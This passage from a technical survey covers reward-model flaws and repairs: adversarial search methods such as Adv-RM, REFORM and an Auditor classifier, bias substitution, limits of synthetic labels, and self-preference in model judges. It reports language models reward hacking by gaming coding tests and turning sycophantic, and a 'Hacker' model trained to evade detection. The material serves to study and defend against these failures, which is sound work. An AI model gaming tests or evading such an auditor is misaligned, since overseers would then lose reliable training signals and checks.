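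Edits can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes one quality of an answer that should matter, such as accuracy, and labels the better version as the winner. It also pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. A reward model that favours bullet points then learns not to reward them when the content is irrelevant. The tie labels are necessary partly because editing one feature can accidentally change others.

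### How RewardExplainer works

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response above another, and uses edits to check the explanations.

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and the explainer learns to imitate them. Each explanation names one behaviour, such as answering the question before giving background.
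2. The explainer writes several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the edited responses. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.
5. The explainer trains with DPO to prefer explanations that passed over ones that did not.

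In one example, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly. Adding a direct denial to the start of a confused answer raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the denial to the end of a better answer lowered its reward from 7.1 to 5.8. Both changes support the explanation that the reward model gives higher rewards to direct answers. But the first edit also added a correct statement to an answer that had implied cattle have wings, so some of the increase may have been due to accuracy.

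Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter would pass. The tests count even the smallest movement in the right direction, so a passing explanation may account for little of the original difference.

### Six biases and an attempt to remove them

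A behaviour that raises the reward isn't necessarily a bias. For example, the reward model may give numbered steps a higher reward because they make an answer clearer. He and colleagues therefore looked for explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model's preference differed from the human label. They identified six likely biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They illustrate these with a question about a model whose expected accuracy is around 70% and a short answer that repeats this figure.

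| Bias | Change to the short answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | States the same figure again in a second sentence |
| Polished style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and uses other formal wording |
| Mirroring | Repeats background from the question |
| Broader scope | Mentions precision and recall, which the user did not ask about |
| Assertiveness | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of 80–90%, which the question does not support |

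To correct a reward model, the researchers took pairs with known preferences and had GPT-4o add one of the biases to the rejected response. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the chosen response was still better and did not show the same bias. This left 528 to 811 edited pairs for each reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

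Each cell in the next table gives the score before retraining, after training on ordinary pairs, and after training on the mixture. The first two benchmarks test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge responses.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2; 74.8; 77.8 | 62.6; 65.1; 70.4 | 58.6; 59.4; 60.3 |
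| RM-Mistral | 70.2; 76.2; 78.7 | 69.0; 70.1; 74.5 | 63.5; 61.6; 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9; 77.6; 78.0 | 75.8; 76.4; 76.6 | 70.7; 71.5; 70.3 |

The edited pairs clearly helped FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the two models' improvement on RewardHackBench. Skywork was the strongest of the three models at the start. The edited pairs added less than half a point to its score on either bias benchmark, and its JudgeBench score ended 1.2 points below the control's.

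The sycophancy results show most clearly that targeted examples can help. Training on ordinary pairs lowered all three reward models' scores for resisting sycophantic responses by 2 to 5 points. With the edited pairs, FsfairX and RM-Mistral ended above their original scores, while Skywork still ended below its original score, but by less than with ordinary pairs.

One set of corrections is unlikely to suit every reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) found that the most useful attributes to correct varied with both the reward model and the dataset, so a fixed correction was less effective. RewardExplainer can look for biases in each reward model separately, but it can only explain differences between the responses it receives. If none of those responses exploits a particular flaw in the reward model, RewardExplainer will miss that flaw.

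## Searching for behaviour that a reward model wrongly scores highly

Adversarial search looks for responses that exploit a reward model's flaws, so it can supply the ones RewardExplainer needs. Developers train or steer a language model to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly, then retrain the reward model with those responses as rejected examples. ReQueST's high-reward queries had a similar purpose, but a user judged each one.

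### Confident errors

Uncertainty sampling is used to get feedback on behaviour whose reward is in doubt, while adversarial search is used to find behaviour that the reward model scores highly, perhaps with great confidence, but that people would reject. The search focuses on scores that are too high, rather than too low, because an agent seeks out high rewards and avoids low ones.

A formula for reinforcement learning shows how lopsided the damage is. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Under the standard penalty, the ideal result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

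(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a bad response has an original probability of 1 in 10,000, every other response has a reward of 0, and β is 1. If the reward model wrongly gives the bad response a reward of 10, its probability rises to 69%. If the reward model makes the opposite mistake and gives an equally rare good response a reward of −10, the language model merely stops writing something that it almost never wrote. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a rare bad response.

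Looking for unusual text would not be enough either. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Random strings of tokens received an average reward of −3.4, compared with 17.5 for reference answers written by GPT-5. Nonsense found by optimisation averaged 34 with one version of the search and 44 with another, and almost all of it scored above the reference answer to the same prompt. Both kinds of nonsense were off-distribution, so being off-distribution does not by itself explain the high scores. A query method that selected only for novelty would have found mostly strings that this reward model already scores correctly.

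### How Adv-RM searches

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to find errors in a target reward model. The method compares the target's scores with those of a second reward model, after rescaling both sets to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Searching for the largest difference between the two scores can lead to good responses. In this invented example, the target gives ordinary responses an average score of 0.

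| Response | Target's score | Comparison score | Difference | Target's score − 10 × comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −12 |
| B: bad, but the target overrates it | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| C: bad, and both models rate it low | −3 | −3 | 0 | 27 |

Maximising the difference selects A, although both reward models rate it well. Giving the comparison score ten times the weight puts B ahead of A, but puts C ahead of both. Adv-RM therefore also requires the target's score to exceed a threshold, which rules out C. The adversarial language model receives

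reward = r_target(x, y) − λ · r_comparison(x, y), if r_target(x, y) > T(x)

reward = r_target(x, y) − C, otherwise

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

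The full procedure has five steps.

1. Train the adversarial language model with this reward, starting from an ordinary chat model.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and its weighted difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
3. Pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary response as the preferred one.
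4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Search for errors in the new reward model, and repeat.

Nobody checks the labels in step 3, so the method depends on the adversarial response really being worse.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the parts of the search in a simulation that used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They counted an error only if the target scored the response above average and the simulated judge scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts. Without the filter in step 2, it succeeded on 73%. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced this to 16%, and removing the threshold reduced it to zero, which is consistent with responses A and C in the example.

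Ordinary reinforcement learning against the target succeeded on only 3% of the same prompts, even when run for three times the usual number of steps. Its responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Simply optimising harder is therefore an inefficient way to collect clear errors.

### What people made of the errors

Bukharin and colleagues next searched for errors in three leading reward models of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four people judged 50 pairs of responses for each search method without knowing which method had produced them. For Bukharin and colleagues' method, they confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of the pairs for the 27-billion model, 83% for the 70-billion model and 79% for the 340-billion model. The figures were 18% to 24% for prolonged reinforcement learning and 13% to 20% for replacing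 words with synonyms.

The overrated responses had defects that a reader would notice at once. Each reward model had a different weakness, and examples found for one transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a fixed list of known flaws would be a poor basis for repairing a new reward model.

Language models were less reliable judges of the same errors. People confirmed 83% of the errors for the 70-billion-parameter reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. A developer relying on Llama would have thought that reward model much safer than it was.

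In the simulation, disagreement between reward models was almost uncorrelated with true quality for ordinary responses (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation for adversarial ones (−0.70). The result for ordinary responses fits Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement tracks error only weakly, and it suggests that penalising all disagreement while training a language model would mostly add noise. Very high disagreement can still be a useful warning. However, the search was designed to push adversarial responses towards low comparison scores, so the stronger correlation may not hold for other kinds of unusual responses.

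### Training on the errors

To test the repair, Bukharin and colleagues trained language models with 8 billion parameters on the rewards from repaired and ordinary reward models. With Adv-RM, the models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. In the simulation, the highest quality reached rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality did not collapse afterwards, so developers would have less need to guess when to stop training.

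A simpler method, which adds pairs containing responses to unrelated prompts, was also competitive. Training with Adv-RM was still much more stable, which suggests that the reward model learned something from the targeted errors that it did not learn from random mismatches.

The repair raised the score on RewardBench, the standard test of reward models, only from 83.3 to 84.0, with a gain on difficult conversations and a small loss on easy ones. RewardBench measures accuracy on a fixed set of responses, few of which are likely to exploit the flaws that optimisation finds. A developer looking only at that score would have concluded that the repair achieved almost nothing.

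Adv-RM used about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Training an ordinary reward model and language model took 224 GPU-hours. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 GPU-hours for the search and 32 for retraining the reward model, which brought the total to 672 after two rounds.

About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best language model in the simulation, and larger amounts made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses are not very diverse. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever trick earns the most reward, so later examples largely repeat earlier ones. Adding thousands of them also reduces the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, which train the reward model to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

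After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought little benefit. The reward model could still have had flaws, because Adv-RM can find an overrated response only if the comparison model rates it low. It therefore misses errors that both models make.

### Using the reward model to guide its own search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, which needs no comparison model. It uses the reward model under test to steer a language model one token at a time.

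To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model on preference data with every label reversed, so that it tends to write responses people would reject. At each step, REFORM takes this model's five most likely next tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

r(prompt, text so far + token) + α · log p(token)

The first term favours tokens that raise the reward, the second favours fluent text, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 1 and two tokens are available. One has a reward of 2.0 and a probability of 10%, for a total of −0.3. The other has a reward of 1.5 and a probability of 50%, for a total of 0.8, so REFORM chooses it. The reward for unfinished text is only a rough guide, because reward models are trained on complete responses.

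REFORM also searches for the opposite error by steering a language model trained on the correct labels towards good responses that get low scores. These errors are less dangerous when a policy is optimised against the reward model, but they can discourage useful behaviour. Similarly, a cost model that wrongly marks a safe street as dangerous keeps the delivery car from using it.

Pathmanathan and Huang generate variants of both responses in the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence the reward model. They keep the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking, label them according to which language model wrote them, and train a new reward model on the old and new pairs. The new pairs enlarged the training sets by about 10%.

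The new reward models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to unusual capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither drop is clear evidence of harm. Language models trained on the new rewards were about as good as those trained on the old ones, or slightly better.

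When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the existing reward model on only the new examples, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, close to guessing. Like the results with too much Adv-RM data, this suggests that corrections need to be mixed with plenty of ordinary comparisons.

The evidence for REFORM is stronger for underrated good responses than for overrated bad ones. Random changes and prompts based on known attributes found overrated responses about as well as REFORM did. When REFORM considered ten candidate tokens instead of five, it found more overrated responses, but they were less readable. Adv-RM can move much further from ordinary text because it trains a new policy for the search. REFORM doesn't need that training, but it stays among likely tokens. Pathmanathan and Huang did not compare the two methods directly.

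### Errors that reward models share

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison model with a classifier called the Auditor, to catch errors that a comparison model would share with the reward model. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal representation of a response, which is the list of numbers the reward model uses to calculate the final score, and estimates the chance that the response deserves its reward.

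A language model called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards while avoiding detection, and the Auditor learns from the Hacker's latest responses. Some of those responses may be genuinely good, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of exploitation. They calculate

suspicion = (1 − alignment) × excess reward

Alignment compares two directions in the internal representation, one from the rejected response to the preferred response and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Excess reward is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

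Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response 2 and the Hacker's response 4, so the excess reward is 2. If the alignment is 0.9, the suspicion is 0.2, because the Hacker's response seems better in the same way as the preferred one. If the alignment is 0.2, the suspicion is 1.6. This rule assumes that improvement on a prompt lies mostly in one direction, so an excellent answer of an unexpected kind could look suspicious.

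When the researchers train the final language model, they multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate of the chance that the response is genuine. With a power of 1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 if that estimate is 10%.

Beigi and colleagues compared this method with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's examples. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter language model.

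| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Average length in the summary test (tokens) | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the Hacker's examples | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

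Adv-RM reduced all three problems, but much of each remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute what remained to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models had learned from the same data. Retraining on the Hacker's examples removed more of the bad behaviour but also reduced helpfulness. The Auditor worked best, perhaps because it could reduce rewards throughout training, while retraining corrected the reward model only once. Even with the Auditor, the language model gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

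The Auditor uses some outside information. Beigi and colleagues check its examples of good responses against task-specific measures, such as whether code works. Such measures may not exist for open-ended advice. The researchers also stop updating the Auditor before the final training because they assume that ordinary training will exploit the reward model less aggressively than the Hacker did.

### Whether a repair covers other flaws

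In the same study, a Hacker trained only to game coding tests also became more sycophantic, and an Auditor trained on one problem helped suppress the others. This suggests that some flaws have a common source. Retraining a reward model against particular changes to the text has given narrower protection.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several kinds of adversarial training on reward models and two kinds of search model. It tests the reward models on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, making small edits to rejected responses and inserting unrelated sentences into good ones. Training against edits often gave little protection against insertions, and vice versa. Reward models were a partial exception, since training on insertions also made them more resistant to edits.

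Combining the methods gave the broadest protection. For two types of edit, the share of rejected responses that the search could push above the preferred one fell from 93% to 63% and from 95% to 65%. For a third type, which replaces words with others that fit the context, the share fell only from 99% to 97%, although the search needed more edits. Inserted sentences rarely raised the score before training and almost never did afterwards. Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

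The benefit for language models trained on these rewards was small but statistically significant. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the responses of the model trained with the combined method 46% of the time and those of the model trained with the unrepaired reward model 43% of the time, with the rest tied. The model trained with the repaired reward model also stayed closer to its original behaviour.

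Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and found that smaller budgets could make a reward model look much more robust than it was. Similarly, when a search stops finding errors after a repair, it may have been too limited to find any that remain. Reports of a failed search therefore need to include how much computation it had and what kinds of change it could make.

### When removing one bias makes something else worse

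A repair can also fix the flaw it targets and still make the language model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimisation can shift to a related bias when developers remove one. Length, confidence and flattery often occur together in responses, so reducing the reward for one can change how much the language model gains from another.

Their main experiment trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on rewards from a leading reward model with 8 billion. To discourage long answers, they used

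adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, a response of 200 tokens loses 16 points and one of 150 tokens loses 12, so the longer response needs 4 more points to make up for its length. The researchers ran 600 training steps with four random seeds for each value of λ.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
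| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated in those answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But the strongest penalty made the model less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers. Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused these changes. With λ = 4, the changes were in the same direction but near or within the margin of error. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

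Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers have less room for hedging, which reward models tend to penalise. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. With the strongest penalty, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, with 15 of the extra 19 points coming from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment therefore clearly shows that correcting length caused other problems, but gives weaker evidence that optimisation shifted specifically to the reward for confidence. It used one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

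### Why a fixed test can miss the damage

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated only from a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the exact true reward of every response. This is because a correction's effect depends on how features occur together in the responses the language model tends to write, which may differ from those in the test set.

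A simplified version of their proof shows how. Suppose people care only about accuracy, but the reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. The developers remove length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated, so the correction looks perfect. For the language model, under the assumptions of the proof, the effects on average accuracy and confidence are

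change in accuracy = −(correlation of length with accuracy) / β

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

The correlations here are those in the language model's original responses, and β, the penalty for moving away from those responses, is 1. If longer responses tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises accuracy by 0.5. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, the same correction lowers accuracy by 0.5. If longer responses also tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises confidence by 0.5. The reward model, the correction and every test score are the same in all these cases.

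A companion result shows that developers can tell the cases apart by comparing the responses of language models optimised before and after the correction. They need to measure true quality and every other feature that might have become a new target. If they leave out a feature, they may still miss a problem, and the true quality of open-ended responses is expensive to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting optimisation pressure elsewhere. In five of them, including two that Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the resulting language model but did not report enough about side effects, and the remaining 13 did not measure how the model's true quality changed.

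A low average correlation between reward and length can hide a length bias among responses to the same prompt. In one re-evaluation, a published length correction reduced the average correlation across a whole test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. The comparison within a prompt matters more because training compares a language model's answer with its other answers to the same prompt.

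He and colleagues measured bias after retraining on edited pairs, but they used fixed benchmarks, so their scores don't settle this question. The evidence for Adv-RM is better, because Bukharin and colleagues trained language models on the repaired rewards and tracked the length and quality of responses. A fuller test would also measure confidence and sycophancy before and after each round, including in language models trained normally on the repaired reward. Those models should be included because ordinary training can produce any flaw that raises the reward, whereas the adversarial model searches for flaws that the comparison model can recognise.

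## When generated data repeat the learner's own errors

Adv-RM adds about 1,000 preference pairs to a reward model's training data without asking anyone to judge them. Information theory limits how much a reward model can learn from such pairs about what people want. The limit depends on where the labels come from, and it explains why some synthetic labels improve an objective while others only make the learner more confident in its mistakes.

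### What a computed label can teach

Let R be the objective that people really hold, and let D be all the data the learner already has, including any unlabelled recordings behind its world model. Let τ be a generated trajectory and L its label. The conditional mutual information I(R; τ, L | D) is the expected fall in uncertainty about R from seeing τ and L when D is already known. If a program computes both τ and L from D and random numbers, then

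I(R; τ, L | D) = 0

The program's only information about R comes from D. For a given D, the program is equally likely to produce any particular set of trajectories and labels whether or not people object to close passes, so its output adds no evidence for either possibility. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source.

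An outside label changes the result. The information splits into two parts:

I(R; τ, L | D) = I(R; τ | D) + I(R; L | D, τ)

The first part is still zero, because the trajectory comes from D. The second part is the information gain from asking the question, and it can be positive because a person's answer depends on R. In the earlier comparison between the delivery car's trips A and B, this gain was 0.30 bits. The generator makes the question possible, but all the new information about the objective comes from the answer.

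Suppose a computer answers that question instead, picking A with probability 42.5%, the average of the forecasts under the two equally likely objectives. The probability of its answer is the same whichever objective is correct, so the developers should not change their belief. If they treat it as a human answer, measured uncertainty will drop by 0.30 bits on average, as it would with a real human answer. If they keep drawing answers from the updated belief, they will end up almost certain of one objective, with a 50% chance that it is the wrong one.

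The theorem limits what can be learned from D, but a real learner may not have learned everything that D implies. For example, a small model trained on the average predictions of a large ensemble may predict preferences better than a small model trained on the original labels alone. This training can be well worthwhile, even though it adds no evidence about what people want.

### Assumptions and borrowed knowledge

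A synthetic label can add information if it reflects a correct assumption that comes from the developers rather than the data. For example, developers might assume that a car's colour doesn't affect how people judge a trip, and copy each label to recoloured versions of the video. A wrong assumption spreads errors in the same way. Copying labels to mirrored videos would train the reward model to give high scores to driving on the wrong side of the road.

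Labels can also contain knowledge from another model, M, that learned from data outside D. A large language model has read a great deal about what people value, which is how the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback could supply useful preferences without human labellers. But however many trajectories M labels, the total information cannot exceed what M knows:

I(R; τ₁, L₁, …, τₙ, Lₙ | D) ≤ I(R; M | D)

More labels from M can teach the learner to imitate M more closely. They cannot show where M is wrong about people.

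Adv-RM relies mainly on the assumption that a response is worse than an ordinary one if the target model scores it highly and the comparison model scores it very low. In the simulated experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the two models learned from the same preferences and differed only in the random order of the data, so the adversarial labels added nothing to D except this assumption. Bukharin and colleagues justify it by arguing that off-distribution responses differ from the expert responses in the data and are therefore likely to be poor. If an excellent but unusual answer received these scores, the method would train the reward model to reject it.

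In the attacks on published reward models, the comparison model was a separate reward model, which may have contributed information of its own. Human checks confirmed most of the errors these attacks found, with standard errors of at most about 6 points. These checks provide outside information about the labelling rule itself, and testing the rule on a sample takes far less human time than labelling every pair. However, the checked pairs came from attacks on the three published models, while the retraining experiments used smaller reward models, so the checks did not directly cover the labels used for retraining.

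### Behaviour that the generator never produces

An outside label can correct the objective only for behaviour that is generated. If the car's generator learned from recordings in which nobody drives on the pavement, it may never produce a trip that includes pavement driving, so labellers may never judge one.

Retraining a generator on its own output can widen these gaps. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Over successive generations, a model first loses the rare parts of the original data, and eventually its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

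Suppose 1 in 1,000 recorded trips includes a close pass, and a generator produces trips in the same proportions as its training data. The chance that 1,000 generated trips contain no close pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A new generator trained only on those trips would never produce one. If each generator is trained only on 1,000 trips from the previous one, the chance that close passes have disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

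Here each generation's data replace the previous data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that collapse doesn't occur if developers add the synthetic data to the real data instead. A calculation shows why. Suppose a model learns only the average speed of 100 trips and generates 100 new trips with speeds scattered around that average. The next model then learns from the new trips.

- If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh error of the same typical size. After 100 generations, the variance of the estimate is 100 times its original value.
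- If each batch joins all the earlier ones, the hundredth batch is only 1% of the data, so its error moves the average only a hundredth as far. The variance is its original value times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

Keeping the real recordings therefore preserves what they contain but cannot supply behaviour they lack. Both papers also study generative models, not reward models. Human filtering of the generated data is closer to labelling queries, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* leaves it to future work.

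Some learners may even benefit from training on each other's output. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive generations can settle on a stable, structured dataset, although the theory covers only linear networks.

Using several generators may add less variety than developers hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which language models, even those from different families, gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests.

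### Errors that every model shares

Suppose five reward models classify trips as safe or unsafe, and each is wrong on 20% of them. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on 0.2⁵ of the trips, or about 0.03%. But suppose a gap in their shared training data makes all five wrong on the same 15% of trips. Each model can still have an error rate of 20% if it misjudges about 6% of the remaining trips, so testing one model at a time would not reveal the shared errors.

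| | Independent errors | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| All five are wrong | 0.03% | 15% |
| All five agree | 33% | 78% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 19% |

A method that selects queries only where the models disagree would never select the 15%. A larger ensemble would not help, because the common cause would lead even 100 models to make errors on the same trips.

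Pretraining is one such common cause. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to choose the best of several summaries. When the five came from separately pretrained language models, the chosen summaries beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% when the five shared one pretrained model, and 85.3% on average for a single reward model. Varying the pretraining therefore helped, although all the models learned from samples of the same text collection.

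Even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, they all shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model on the ensemble's average reward, about half of its answers became lists. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. The same kind of training doubled the length of summaries.

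Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but that all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They expect the same weakness in dropout and epistemic neural networks, because those methods don't measure distance from the training data either.

Models from different companies can be wrong on the same items. Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

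Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between the models' errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise this above 2.6. Majority voting was 72% accurate, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. On RewardBench, the panel was worth 2.0 votes and was 92.7% accurate, while the best single judge was 95.5% accurate.

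Choosing one judge per family did not make the judges' errors independent. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them, and each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from different companies.

Agreement between the judges was still informative. They were right on 91% of the items they all agreed on and 63% of the others. But 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent, so human checks should include unanimous cases. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, and many of the sentences were deliberately ambiguous, so current models may share fewer errors on other tasks.

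### Models that label their own kind of output

Researchers sometimes extend a small set of human comparisons by pseudo-labelling. They use a reward model to predict the preference for each unlabelled pair, then train the model on the predictions above a confidence threshold as if they were human labels.

Suppose the car's reward model has learned the progress-only objective, and any preference it predicts with at least 95% confidence is added to the training data. The model predicts a 95.3% chance that people prefer trip C, which has two close passes, to trip B, which has none, so the pair is added with C as the winner. The predicted reward gap is already 3, but the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on this pair widens it.

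At first, the model gives only a 73% probability that people prefer A to B, so that pair stays out of the training set. If training triples all the rewards, that probability rises to 95% and the pair enters too. The model's confidence in this second mistake would increase without any new evidence. Using its original probabilities as the training targets instead would have no effect, because they already match its predictions.

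Pseudo-labelling works when the objective changes little between similar trips, so that confident predictions near the human labels are usually right. This assumption is least likely to hold for the unfamiliar behaviour that synthetic trajectories are meant to cover. A confidence threshold doesn't help with shared errors either. In the example with a common cause, 19% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

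A related problem arises when language models judge other language models, because a judge may favour its own answers. It may also rank them highly because they are better, so a raw win rate doesn't measure this bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgements of the same answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the sources hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

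Win rates would have given a very different measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the whole panel also ranked its answers best, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in 18.8% of comparisons but ranked it higher than the rest of the panel did.

Revealing the writers' names reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding them is not an adequate remedy. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges differ systematically about their own work but does not show which judges are right.

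The bias extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, and no judge was shown its own text. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family as the model that wrote them than from the other judges. Accounting for human verdicts did not reduce the effect.

Familiarity may be part of the cause. On average, judges assigned each token about twice the probability when a text came from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the association between family and support by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove causation, because something else could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

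Judges that handle images show a similar pattern. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that the judge favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. But some judges score their own outputs too low, so subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores would not work. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found biases from −38% to +90%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a negative bias in Llama 3 8B after controlling for quality.

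Training can amplify a small bias. Suppose two styles are equally good, but the judge picks its own model family's style 57% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of 0.28, and more labels from the same judge reduce the reward model's uncertainty about the gap without correcting the bias. With a penalty strength β of 0.1 in the reinforcement learning formula from the previous section, the ideal trained model's odds of using the favoured style over the other would be 17 times what they were before training.

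*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where one language model writes training data for a student and a related model judges that student. It compared a student trained on text from GPT-4o with one trained on text from Gemini 1.5. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student, the one trained on the related model's text, exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student.

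| Relation between the writer of the data and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
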